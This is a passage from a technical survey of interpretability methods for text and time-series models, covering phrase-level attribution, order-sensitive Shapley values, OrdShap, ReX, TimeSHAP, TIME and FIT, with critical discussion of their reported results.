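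In one illustration, "very" and "good" first combine into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" then makes it negative. A tree can also show where a model makes an error. In one SST review, the LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. It made its error only when it combined the two phrases and scored the result as positive.

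Singh and colleagues call the change in a group's score when a word joins it an interaction, but they don't subtract that word's own score. If a model just adds up its words' scores, "superb" raises the score of any phrase it joins, so ACD may select the word even though nothing interacts. The tree shows which phrases have high scores, but a reader who wants the interactions still has to subtract the score of each added word.

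### Whether a phrase score should depend on its context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that CD and ACD scores depend on words outside the phrase. In CD, this dependence arises when the method divides the output of an activation function between the phrase and the remainder. Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh function. The phrase gets tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 if the remainder contributes 0, but ½[tanh(1) + tanh(3) − tanh(2)] ≈ 0.40 if the remainder contributes 2. ACD uses a different rule for activation functions, but it divides each bias in proportion to the sizes of the two parts, so the phrase's share still depends on the other words.

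Jin and colleagues argue that this distorts interactions, because the extra effect of joining two phrases should be the score of the pair minus what each phrase contributes independently of the other. Their alternative, sampling and occlusion (SOC), averages over different contexts. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", it replaces the neighbouring words with words sampled from a small language model trained on the same data. It runs the classifier on the result, once with "very" and once with padding in its place, and averages the difference over many samples:

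$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(p, \text{context}_k) - s(\text{padding}, \text{context}_k)\bigr]$$

Here, s is the model's output, p is the phrase and K is the number of samples. The experiments used K = 20 and resampled ten neighbouring words, so each phrase took 40 model runs. SOC works with any model. A second version, SCD, uses the same sampling within contextual decomposition.

The table shows the correlation between each method's phrase scores and the human labels in SST, for an LSTM and for BERT, a transformer. Transformers process all the words of a text in parallel and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them.

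| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP, which scores single words | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Masking the phrase | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| CD | 0.31 | 0.47 |

SOC is clearly better than CD and ACD on BERT. On the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone does as well as SOC with a fraction of the computation. GradSHAP, an additive method, scores nearly the same as SCD on BERT, so a method can achieve a high correlation in this test without capturing how words combine.

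The objection is valid for comparing phrases, because subtracting scores makes sense only if they measure the same thing. But a score averaged over contexts describes how the model usually treats a phrase, which Jin and colleagues accept is closer to a global explanation. Someone who wants to know what "favorite" did in one review needs the actual context. SOC also keeps the words outside the resampled region, so its scores still depend partly on context in long texts.

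### HEDGE

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, which splits a text from the top down. It starts with the whole text, cuts it where the two sides interact least, and repeats this on the pieces until only single words remain. It measures the interaction between two sides with the Shapley interaction index, treating each piece of text as one feature and considering only nearby pieces. HEDGE also scores each piece separately by running the model with all other words replaced by padding, then subtracting the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class.

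For the review "a waste of good performance", HEDGE found the phrase "waste of good" partway down the tree. A bottom-up version joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step. Chen, Zheng and Ji explain that the bottom of the tree has the most pieces, so errors in the interaction scores are largest there and carry over into later merges. A weakness of HEDGE's splitting rule is that, as written, it cuts at the lowest signed score rather than the one closest to zero, so it would separate two words with a strong negative interaction before two words that don't interact at all.

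HEDGE came first in deletion tests on LSTM, convolutional and BERT models. Deleting the 20% of words it scored highest lowered BERT's confidence by 0.479 on SST, against 0.464 when words were scored by leaving out one at a time. On longer IMDB reviews, the drop was 0.411, against 0.355 for sampled Shapley values. However, these tests use only the single-word scores at the bottom of HEDGE's tree, so they don't show that it splits the text into the right phrases. The ACD, SOC and HEDGE papers also report tests of their explanations on people, but those tests don't measure whether the scores match the model.

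### Transformers and distant words

Attention can connect any two words in a text directly, so we have less reason to expect a transformer's interactions to stay within phrases. In an invented model for "neither funny nor moving", "funny" and "moving" each add 1 to the output, "neither" reverses the sign of both, and "nor" does nothing. The four words form ten contiguous phrases and five groups with gaps. One of these five is "neither" and "moving", which have an interaction of −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2.

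A tree of contiguous phrases captures this effect only at the top. It might join "neither funny", with a score of −1, to "nor moving", with a score of +1. The whole phrase scores −2, so their interaction is −2 − (−1) − 1 = −2. The size is right, but the tree doesn't show that "neither" and "moving" are responsible for the interaction. If the two words are far apart, L-Shapley with a small window never unmasks them together, so it misses the interaction.

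Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, build a tree from the bottom up that can merge any two groups of words, even if they aren't adjacent. They measure how much each group's score changes when the other is removed, then merge the pair with the largest total change. In one test example, BERT classified whether one sentence followed from another, and the tree linked "has a" in one sentence to "available" in the other. A tree of contiguous phrases could link these words only by joining almost everything between them.

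Across SST and this sentence-pair task, masking or deleting the words their method ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence by 63 percentage points on average, compared with 55 for HEDGE and 48 for ACD. A version of their method that could merge only neighbours did worse on both tasks at every share of masked words, but still beat random merging. Restricting the tree to neighbours therefore loses information but keeps much of the benefit. Jin and colleagues found that resampling a wider context stopped helping beyond a certain point on SST, which suggests that most interactions in short reviews are local, though tasks that compare two sentences are a harder case.

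Without the restriction, the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the text length. *PE* (2024) builds such trees faster by using hyperbolic geometry, which suits tree-like structures. SPEX and ProxySPEX also allow gaps and have been the more direct way to find interactions in larger language models, though they return a list of groups instead of a tree.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapt contextual decomposition to transformers in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. They add rules for attention, which weighs each word by how well it matches the word being processed. The relevant part of a match uses only the relevant parts of both words, and everything else goes to the remainder. The starting part can be any activity inside the network, so they trace the influence of attention heads, the units that carry out attention, instead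 of phrases. On three standard language-model tasks, the method scored an average of 97% at picking out the heads that researchers had previously identified by hand, where guessing would score 50%. It took seconds, while an established method often took hours. This is good evidence that the decomposition can find important components, but it doesn't test whether its phrase scores are right.

### Being adjacent and being in order

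Like single-word scores, phrase scores don't show what would happen if the words changed places. Suppose one model adds 4 to the output whenever "not" and "bad" both occur, while another does so only when "not" comes directly before "bad". The two models can give the same outputs for "not", "bad" and "not bad", so any method that only masks words would give them the same phrase scores. But only the first model adds 4 for "bad, not funny". Methods that use the network's internal computations, such as CD, might give the two models different scores, but those scores still wouldn't give the output for the swapped words.

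Chen, Zheng and Ji test HEDGE with a cohesion score. They take the most important phrase out of a text, put its words back one by one at random positions, and measure how far the model's confidence falls, averaged over 100 shuffles. On SST, confidence fell by 0.124 for BERT but only 0.020 for the LSTM, so BERT was more sensitive to the shuffling. However, shuffling breaks up the phrase, changes the order of its words and often makes the text ungrammatical, and we can't tell from the score how much each of these contributed to the fall.

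Two smaller changes would help: swapping two neighbouring words, which changes their order but keeps them adjacent, and inserting a neutral word between them, which separates them but keeps their order. Neither gives a score for position itself, because that requires comparing the same words in many different arrangements.

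## Separating what a feature is from where it stands in a sequence

Masking removes features without moving them, so scores computed from masked copies cannot show what a model would do with the same features in a different order.

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game in which a player draws items from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. A bag is worth nothing by itself. If the player draws a hat and then a bag, the sequence is worth 0, and it is still worth 0 if we mask either item or both. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, and so is the interaction. The same two items are worth 3 in the opposite order, but a reader who saw only these zeros would conclude that neither item matters.

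### Absolute position and relative order

A model can respond to a feature's absolute position, counted from the start of the sequence, or to relative order, meaning which features come before or after others. For example, a review classifier uses absolute position if it gives extra weight to the first sentence, and relative order if it reverses the effect of "bad" when "not" comes just before it. Adding a word at the front of a text shifts the absolute position of every existing word by one but keeps their relative order, while swapping two words changes both.

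Separating a feature from its position helps us judge whether a model has learned the right thing. Negation works the same way at the start of a review as at the end, so a model that handles it only in certain positions has learned something other than grammar. But in a recording with a meaningful starting point, the model may be right to use absolute position.

### Order-sensitive Shapley Values

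Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, give each word one player for its content and one for its position, so a sentence of n words becomes a game with 2n players. The method masks a word as usual when its content player is missing, and reshuffles the words whose position players are missing. The usual Shapley formula, with 2n in place of d, then gives every player a score. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual sentence and the output with no players present.

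Reshuffling can be absolute or relative. Suppose the sequence is a, b, c, d, and only the position players of a and b are present. Absolute reshuffling keeps a and b in the first two slots and shuffles the rest, which gives abcd or abdc. Relative reshuffling keeps a and b in the same order and the same distance apart but lets them move together along the sequence, so it also allows cabd, dabc, cdab and dcab. A position scores highly under absolute reshuffling if the output changes when the word leaves its slot, but under relative reshuffling only if the output changes when the word moves relative to the other words.

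We can apply the relative version to the hat and the bag, which have four players. If both position players are present, the items keep their original order. If either is missing, the two orders are equally likely, so the average output with both items unmasked is 1.5. The Shapley formula then gives these scores:

| Sequence | Output | Each item | Each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, bag | 0 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
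| Bag, hat | 3 | +1.125 | +0.375 |

In the first row, the items raise the output and their positions cancel the gain. Ordinary Shapley values for that sequence are all zero.

### Three models that look for duplicates

Lu and Datta first tested the method on models that follow known rules. They trained LSTMs and small transformers to classify sequences of eight symbols drawn from a set of 200. The first task was to detect a duplicate at the very start, the second to detect two equal neighbours anywhere, and the third to detect any repeated symbol. Every model was at least 98% accurate. They then explained the models' outputs on 1,000 sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, which satisfy all three rules.

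Ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three models and split the credit equally between the first two symbols. The order-sensitive scores also assigned credit to the positions of those two symbols in the first two models, but none to positions in the third.

Comparing the two kinds of reshuffling also distinguished the first model from the second. For the model that detects equal neighbours, both kinds gave similar scores, because the pair can move along the sequence without changing the answer. For the model that detects a duplicate only at the start, relative reshuffling spread the credit over all eight positions, because moving any symbol almost always pushes the first two out of place.

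Lu and Datta compared all these scores with the ideal answer for each task. For the LSTMs, the correlation was 0.97 with absolute reshuffling, 0.90 with relative reshuffling and 0.76 with ordinary Shapley values. Results for the transformers were nearly the same. Ordinary Shapley values have no position scores, so Lu and Datta filled in zeros. A method with perfect word scores and zeros for every position would average about 0.77 over the three tasks, so the 0.76 reflects only the missing scores, which makes the gap with 0.97 less impressive. The test does show that the new scores pick out the right positions. Gradient-based methods, which Lu and Datta applied to the part of a transformer's input that encodes position, had a correlation of at most 0.40.

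The extra players make the method more expensive. It needed 2,300 to 2,500 model evaluations per sequence, against about 330 for ordinary Shapley values.

### Word order in BERT and its relatives

Lu and Datta cite earlier studies which found that shuffling a sentence's words hardly lowered BERT's accuracy on many tasks. They used position scores to find where a model was ignoring word order, then wrote new test sentences to exploit that weakness. The models they tested date from 2018 and 2019, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure would work on any model.

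The first task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The HANS challenge set contains pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors", which have the same words but different meanings. BERT was right on less than 20% of the pairs where the second sentence does not follow. Lu and Datta compared it with two retrained versions, one given extra training on sentences with subject and object swapped, and the other on examples that a simple model without word order could not learn.

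The table shows the total scores of all words and of all positions on such pairs. A positive score means that the words or positions push the model towards "follows", which is the wrong answer for these pairs. The last column shows the scores on Lu and Datta's own test, in which the second sentence is an exact copy of the first and therefore always follows.

| Model | Words | Positions | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on copied sentences |
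|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | +1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Swapped sentences added | +0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Retrained on hard examples | +0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

Adding swapped sentences improved accuracy on HANS but left the position scores almost unchanged. The model had mostly learned to rely less on shared words, so it often predicted that a sentence does not follow from itself. On the pairs with swapped nouns, ordinary Shapley values looked the same for both retrained models, so they would not have revealed this difference. The original model's position scores total −0.60, so word order did affect its predictions, though not enough to outweigh the shared words. Lu and Datta therefore go too far when they write in their abstract that this model uses only the occurrence of words.

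The second task was negation, with template sentences such as "The movie is not good". The position scores for "not bad" were high in all four models, as we would hope. The scores for "not good" were smaller, and they were negligible in BERT and its compressed version, DistilBERT. Lu and Datta attribute this to the models already treating "not" as a negative word. A model therefore only has to add up the two words to get "not good" right, but it has to combine them for "not bad".

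This suggested a way to make the models fail, so Lu and Datta appended phrases to positive sentences to make new ones such as "The movie is good not gonna lie", in which "not" follows the adjective. Accuracy fell from 100% to 85% for both BERT and DistilBERT. It stayed at 100% for RoBERTa and StructBERT, two later models with improved training and larger position scores on "not good". Adding a comma before the phrase, or moving the phrase to the front, brought accuracy back to at least 96%. The word "not" therefore caused these errors only when it stood right next to the adjective.

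The third task was to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "the surgeons that owe the chef are short", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. Position scores were larger here than in the classification tasks. The position of the word "that" mattered but its content hardly did, which makes sense because the word marks where a clause begins.

In these sentences, the subject's position also scored higher with absolute than with relative reshuffling, so the models seemed to rely on finding the subject near the start. Putting a single punctuation mark or similar symbol in front of the sentence lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points. In sentences such as "the surgeons that the chef owes are short", the two kinds of reshuffling gave similar scores, and accuracy fell for only one of the four models, by 5 points. (Lu and Datta's discussion mixes up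 the two sentence types in places, but their table is clear.)

### OrdShap

OrdShap, the method that Hill and colleagues propose, gives each feature a score for every position it could occupy. To score feature i at position ℓ, put i there, arrange the other features at random, compute the ordinary Shapley value of i for that arrangement, and average over all arrangements:

$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{(d-1)!}\sum_{\sigma:\ i \text{ at } \ell} \phi_i(\sigma)$$

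Here σ is an arrangement of all d features, and φᵢ(σ) is the Shapley value of i in that arrangement. The result is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each position. A feature's value importance is the average of its row. Its position importance is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row, so it is positive if the feature contributes more in later positions.

With two items, each cell of the table involves only one arrangement. If the hat is in position 2, the bag is in position 1 and the output is 3. Neither item is worth anything without the other, so each gets half of this, or 1.5. If the hat is in position 1, both get 0.

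| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +1.5 |
| Bag | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

Both items matter, the hat is better late, and the bag is better early.

Hill and colleagues' own example is longer, with three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves that are worth nothing without a left-hand one. They first note that hats are worth more in later positions, but then contradict this by describing the hat's position importance as strongly negative. According to the payoffs, a hat in position ℓ of six comes after the bag with probability (ℓ − 1)/5, in which case it gets half of 3. Its row therefore rises from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.3, which gives a position importance of +0.3. The bag's row falls from 4.5 to 0, for a position importance of −0.9, so the strongly negative score belongs to the bag. In the slides for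 their talk, they also explain a positive score as "more important when later in the sequence".

### Limits of the OrdShap scores

Because OrdShap averages over all arrangements, it gives [Bag, Hat] and [Hat, Bag] the same table, although the model outputs 3 for one and 0 for the other. The two value importances add up to 1.5, the average of these outputs. Hill and colleagues prove that value importance is the Shapley value of a game in which each coalition's output is an average over orders. It therefore matches a solution that Sanchez and Bergantiños proposed in 1997 for games with ordered players, and it satisfies versions of the Shapley axioms adapted to such games. The adapted efficiency axiom applies to the average output, not to the output for the sequence the user asked about.

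Reading the cells for the original positions only partly solves this. In the six-item game, those cells are 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for the hats, 1.8 for the bag and 0 for the gloves. They add up to 2.7 rather than the sequence's value of 0, because the other items still move while each cell is computed. Lu and Datta's scores do add up to the change in output for the actual sequence, so they are better for explaining one particular order. OrdShap is better for showing how the output would change if a feature moved.

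Value importance can also reflect a feature's position, though it is easy to misread as the part of the feature's effect that does not depend on position. One of Hill and colleagues' synthetic models adds up the values of ten tokens. Token C has a value of 2 in any position, while token B has a value of 0.1i² in position i. If masked tokens count as zero, B's value importance is 3.85, nearly twice that of C, even though B's value depends entirely on its position.

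Position importance is the slope of a straight line, so it can miss effects that don't steadily rise or fall across positions. For example, a feature that contributes 0, 3 and 0 in three positions has a slope of zero, although its position matters a great deal. In such cases we need the full row of contributions.

The table also can't show that the hat's position matters because of the bag. In a second game, a hat is worth 1.5 in position 2, whatever comes before it, and a bag is worth 1.5 in position 1. This game rewards absolute positions, while the first rewards relative order, yet both have the same OrdShap table. Similarly, two models can have the same Shapley values but differ in whether their features interact. An explanation of relative order therefore has to name both features.

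### Hospital stays and film reviews

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on models of intensive-care records and film reviews. The records came from two American datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. Each patient's record was a sequence of up to 150 tests, drugs and infusions from the first 12 hours of the stay. BERT models predicted whether the patient would die and whether the stay would last at least three days. For the IMDB film reviews, the model was DistilBERT and the features were whole sentences.

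To test position importance, they moved the features with the largest scores to the end of the sequence if the score was positive and to the beginning if it was negative. If the scores are right, the model should become more confident in its original prediction, or at least no less confident. They did the same with scores from other attribution methods and with random scores. The table shows the model's average confidence as more features are moved.

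| Model | OrdShap | Best other method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| IMDB | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The fair comparison for OrdShap is with random scores, because the other methods were never meant to show which way a feature should move. OrdShap clearly beat random scores on the hospital models. This is good evidence because the test moves many features at once, while OrdShap's scores describe the average effect of moving one.

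On IMDB the difference was small, and confidence changed fairly little regardless of how the sentences were reordered. This is more recent evidence that a text classifier can largely ignore order, though it concerns the order of sentences rather than words, and DistilBERT is also an old model.

The results for value importance are weaker. Hill and colleagues kept or removed the top-ranked features, shuffled the sequence, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. OrdShap came first in nine of ten comparisons, but often by less than the standard error. On length of stay in MIMIC-III, for example, it scored 0.899 with the top features kept, and KernelSHAP, the sampled version of SHAP, scored 0.898. The shuffling also favours OrdShap, because its value importance score is by definition an average over shuffles.

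One patient's case shows how the two scores differ. The model predicted a stay of under three days, but often predicted a longer one when the same events were reordered. KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score. OrdShap attributed this mainly to the test's position, because a late test shifted the prediction towards a longer stay. Hill and colleagues find this plausible, since the test is routine and gives little information about a patient's condition. However, position here means order in the list of events rather than clock time, and the score describes the model, so it doesn't show what effect testing someone later would have.

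OrdShap is slow. The faster of its two algorithms, which estimates only the two summary scores, took 5 to 55 seconds per input, while KernelSHAP took less than 2. Computing the full table took between 9 and 41 minutes on average.

### Which method came first

Hill and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, OrdShap is the first method to separate the effects of a feature's value and its position. They discuss PoSHAP, an earlier method that averages ordinary scores at each position over a whole dataset, but do not cite Lu and Datta, who made a similar claim three years earlier. Lu and Datta's method already gives every word in a single input one score for its content and another for its position, so Hill and colleagues' claim is wrong in its broad form. OrdShap does add the feature-by-position table and a score that shows in which direction a feature should move. Lu and Datta's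 method shows whether a position helps or hurts, but not where the feature would do better.

### Before-and-after conditions in ReX

*REX* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) adds order to existing explanations instead of defining a new kind of score. It works with methods such as LIME and Anchors that run a model on altered copies of an input. With REX, these copies can also have words removed, which shortens the text, and two neighbouring words swapped. Explanations can include new conditions on a feature's position, such as "'but' is the third word or later", and on the distance between two features, such as "'fails' comes directly after 'never'". The search for an explanation stays the same.

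Liu and Zhang give the example of an LSTM that rates "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors explains both predictions with the same rule, that "never" and "fails" are present. ReX adds to the first rule that "fails" comes directly after "never", and to the second that "fails" comes at least two words after "never".

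ReX improves LIME in a similar way. For "Bob is not a bad boy", ordinary LIME gives "not" and "bad" positive scores, which would suggest that "Bob is a bad boy" is a compliment. With ReX, both words get negative scores, and the condition that "not" comes before "bad" gets the highest positive score. These scores follow the same pattern as the Möbius coefficients of "not bad", except that the positive term also depends on order.

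Liu and Zhang tested ReX on two sentiment models and a model that finds anomalies in heart recordings. With DistilBERT, ReX raised the share of altered copies to which the explanations applied from 6% to 14% for Anchors and from 10% to 51% for LIME, and it also raised precision. On the heart recordings, the precision of Anchors fell from 99% to 94%, but that test had only nine inputs. The gains in coverage come partly from the choice of copies, which ReX's own procedure produced by swapping words and varying the length. An ordinary anchor strictly applies only to texts of the original length.

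They also showed 19 computer science students five sentences with explanations of the LSTM's output, then asked them to predict its output on ten new sentences for each, with "I don't know" as an option. With ordinary anchors, the students gave a prediction 44% of the time, and 48% of those predictions were correct, which is no better than guessing between two classes. With ReX, they gave a prediction 69% of the time, and 87% of those were correct.

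That is a large improvement, but the new sentences again came from ReX's procedure, so many of them tested the information that ordinary anchors lack. Five sentences is also a small sample, and accuracy with ordinary anchors was only 18% for one of them, which lowers the average a good deal. Liu and Zhang report that in about a quarter of all answers, students applied an ordinary anchor to a sentence that it didn't strictly cover. This is an easy mistake to make, because a rule such as "'never' and 'fails' are present" doesn't indicate that order or length might matter.

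### Whether shuffled inputs can explain a model

Most shuffled sentences are gibberish, and a shuffled patient record can contain events in an order that no hospital would produce. Both Shapley-based methods also mask some of the features they shuffle, which makes their inputs even less realistic. Hase and colleagues' objection to masking therefore applies to shuffling too: when inputs are unlike anything in the training data, the output may depend largely on chance details of training.

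Lu and Datta reply that they want to explain the model, not the data. They deliberately include word orders that rarely or never occur, because the model's response to them shows how it encodes order. This is the same argument as for marginal masking, and it is convincing for some questions. For example, finding out whether a model uses order at all requires changing the order and checking whether the predictions change.

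The reply works less well for explaining why a model gave a particular output for a normal sentence. Lu and Datta themselves describe an extreme case, a model that gives the same neutral output for every sentence with any position missing. Suppose only one word of a 20-word sentence affects this model. The word and the 20 positions are all equally necessary, so each gets 1/21 of the credit. Positions receive about 95% in total, spread evenly, so we can't tell from the scores which words need to be in which order. Real models are less extreme, but a model that handles scrambled text poorly will show some of the same effect.

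The high correlations on the duplicate-symbol tasks don't show how well the method works when shuffling produces unnatural sequences, because the original sequences are random and the shuffled ones are just as normal. The hospital experiments don't show this either, because they tested the scores on rearranged records, which may be as unnatural as the ones used to compute the scores.

The new sentences that Lu and Datta wrote are the best answer to the objection. A person might write "The movie is good not gonna lie", and BERT failed on it, as its position scores had suggested it would. The evidence comes from only a few hand-made templates, but it shows that scores from unnatural inputs can predict errors on natural ones.

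ReX avoids some of the problem by swapping only neighbours and, for text, using BERT to suggest replacement words that fit the context. Its altered copies are closer to real sentences, but they show little about what happens when a word moves far. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that realistic alterations are hard to find for some data, such as stock prices. For text, it takes little effort to follow Lu and Datta and check a surprising position score on a few ordinary sentences before relying on it.

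## Explaining predictions from event histories and time series

The hospital records used to test OrdShap listed events in order but left out the time between them. Many models instead take a time series, such as a patient's hourly heart rate, or a long event history, such as every login and payment on a bank account. Neighbouring values in a time series are usually similar (autocorrelation), so masking a single reading removes little information. Effects can also be delayed, as when a stolen password leads to a fraudulent payment days later. Some evidence, such as a slow fall in blood pressure, is visible only across several readings.

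### Masking one time step at a time

Suppose a model raises an alarm if any of three consecutive heart-rate readings is above 120, and all three are. Masking any one of them leaves the alarm on, so a method that masks single readings gives each a score of zero. Masking all three turns the alarm off. The readings are redundant in the sense defined earlier.

In *What Places an Action Boundary?*, Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a model that detects actions in videos. They replaced blocks of neighbouring time steps with material from other videos that did not show the action. They divided the change in the model's score by the sum of the changes from replacing the same steps one at a time. If the steps contributed independently, the ratio would be 1. The table shows the medians.

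| Block length | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUMOS14 (YouTube videos) | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.76 |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 (unedited kitchen recordings) | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.06 |

Lan and colleagues note that other nonlinear effects may contribute to these ratios. Their second measurement is more direct evidence of redundancy. When they restored masked steps in random order, a step on THUMOS14 contributed 1.14 times the average if neither neighbour was present yet, but only 0.50 times if both were. On the kitchen recordings, the figures were 1.22 and 0.34.

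Some of this redundancy comes from how the inputs are constructed. Each time step in THUMOS14 summarises 16 video frames and starts four frames after the previous one, so neighbouring steps share 12 frames. The ratios may be quite different for hourly blood tests.

Shapley values handle redundancy better than masking single steps because they also measure each step's effect when its neighbours are missing. In the alarm example, each reading gets a value of 1/3. Lan and colleagues likewise found that averaging over random orders gave more faithful scores than Integrated Gradients on both datasets, although a single random order did worse.

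### TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) adapts SHAP to recurrent neural networks, which read events one at a time and carry forward a summary of earlier ones. Applying SHAP only to the latest event would give earlier events no credit, so TimeSHAP treats the whole history as a table with a row for each feature and a column for each event. It replaces masked entries with the feature's average in the training data.

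TimeSHAP scores events by masking whole columns of the input and scores features by masking whole rows, which removes a feature such as location from every event at once.

A history of 139 events has 2^139 coalitions of events, so TimeSHAP first merges the old events that seem not to matter:

1. Split the history just before the latest event.
2. Treat the older and newer parts as two players and calculate their exact Shapley values, which takes four model runs.
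3. If the older part's score is below a chosen tolerance, merge all its events into one player and stop. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.

The old events stay in the explanation but share a single score. The test uses only their total effect, so it can merge a strongly positive event with a strongly negative one if the two cancel out.

TimeSHAP can also score a single cell of the table, such as the amount of one payment. It selects the events and features with scores above a threshold and treats each cell where they cross as a separate player. The remaining cells of each selected event form one player, and so do the remaining cells of each selected feature. The merged old events form another player, and all other cells form the last one. In the paper's illustration, a table of 60 events and 10 features has two important events and three important features, which gives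 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 players instead of 600. This greatly reduces the computation but can miss an important cell if its event and feature both have low overall scores.

### The bank-fraud study

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a model that detects account takeovers, in which a fraudster gains access to someone else's bank account. The data contained about 20 million logins, payments and changes to account settings. The researchers explained only histories that the model had flagged as fraud, so the study doesn't show why the model missed other takeovers.

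They report that flagged histories could be cut to 10% of their length. This is true of the median, which fell from 138.5 events to 14 in a sample of 1,000 histories. The mean fell from 182 to 33, or 18% of its original value, and the longest history still had 1,130 events. Pruning also made the scores more stable across ten runs, reducing their standard deviation from 1.71 times the mean to 0.98 times. That is still a lot of variation, although scores close to zero may inflate the ratio.

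The latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average, but individual cases differed widely. In one history of 286 events, the latest payment contributed almost nothing. The largest contribution came from a settings change four events earlier, which was followed by a login and a payment. Fraud analysts recognise this sequence as typical of stolen accounts. But like other masking methods, TimeSHAP can't show whether the order of these events affected the model's output.

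Client age had an average score of 0.090, about the same as event type. This suggested possible discrimination, and a later audit found that false positive rates differed for older clients. The score alone could not have shown that the model was unfair, because older people may be more vulnerable to this kind of fraud, but it helped the team decide what to check.

The main evidence that the explanations are right is that they agreed with what fraud analysts already believed. This is weaker evidence than a deletion test would provide, since experts may find an explanation convincing even when it misdescribes the model.

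### TIME

TIME, which Sood and Craven (2021) present in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, does test whether order matters. It explains what a model relies on across a dataset, so its results are global. It needs a test set with known outcomes, and it measures importance by how much the model's error increases. For each feature, it takes three steps:

1. Replace each patient's whole series for that feature with another patient's. If the error rises, the model relies on the feature.
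2. Find the window that matters. A binary search looks for the longest stretches at the start and end of the series that TIME can swap between patients with very little increase in error. The window is what remains in between.
3. Shuffle each patient's own values within the window. If the error rises, the model relies on their order.

TIME repeats each change many times and counts how often the error is no higher than on the original data. If this never happens in 200 repetitions, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. But if 76 irrelevant features were tested at a threshold of 5%, about four would pass by chance. TIME therefore limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of its findings that are wrong, to 10%. It tests a window only if the feature has passed, and the ordering only if the window has passed.

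Sood and Craven first tested TIME on 100 artificial models, each with five relevant features out of ten. It found 93% of the relevant features, and 4% of the features it reported were irrelevant. The best of the other methods, which shuffled single time steps, found 84%, and 16% of the features it reported were irrelevant. The other methods were given the number of features to report, which helped them, but the test also favoured TIME because every relevant feature had a single continuous window, as TIME assumes.

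They then examined a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital, using 76 features from the first 48 hours of their stay. TIME identified 31 features as important. The windows for these features were nearly always in the more recent hours. For some features the order of values also mattered, which suggests that the model had learned trends.

To check this result, Sood and Craven retrained the model on only the selected features and windows. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original. Models trained on 31 random features and windows averaged 0.801. The selected data therefore contain nearly all the useful information. The test is weaker evidence about what the original model used, because a retrained model can rely on different features that carry the same information. The high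 AUC with random features suggests that many features in the records overlap in this way.

TIME would not have worked for the bank because it needs series of equal length with regular, aligned time steps. It also measures importance by the increase in error, which can hide bias. If a model uses age in a way that changes individual predictions without improving accuracy, swapping ages between people may not raise the error, and TIME would then rate age as unimportant. An auditor looking for bias needs a method that measures changes in the model's output.

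### FIT

FIT, which Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced in 2020, explains why a prediction changed when new data arrived. It suits models that update their prediction at every time step, such as one that estimates a patient's risk every hour. It compares predicted distributions by their KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they become more different. When a comparison requires a missing reading, a second model generates a value that is plausible given the observed data.

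Suppose new readings raise a patient's predicted risk of death from 10% to 40%, a KL divergence of 0.31. We keep only the new heart rate and generate the other new readings with the second model. If the predicted risk is 35%, the remaining divergence from the full prediction is only 0.005, so the heart rate alone accounts for nearly the whole shift.

This example follows Tunyi's (2026) description of FIT in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, where all readings except the scored one are missing. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes the opposite comparison, which removes the scored reading and keeps the rest. If two readings carry the same information, keeping only one gives each a high score because either is enough by itself. Removing only one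 gives each a low score because the other still carries the information.

FIT scores how much a reading shifts the model's prediction when the reading arrives, so it can miss delayed effects. A later method, WinIT, adds up a reading's effects on predictions over a window of time to catch these.

### Direct effects and effects through other values

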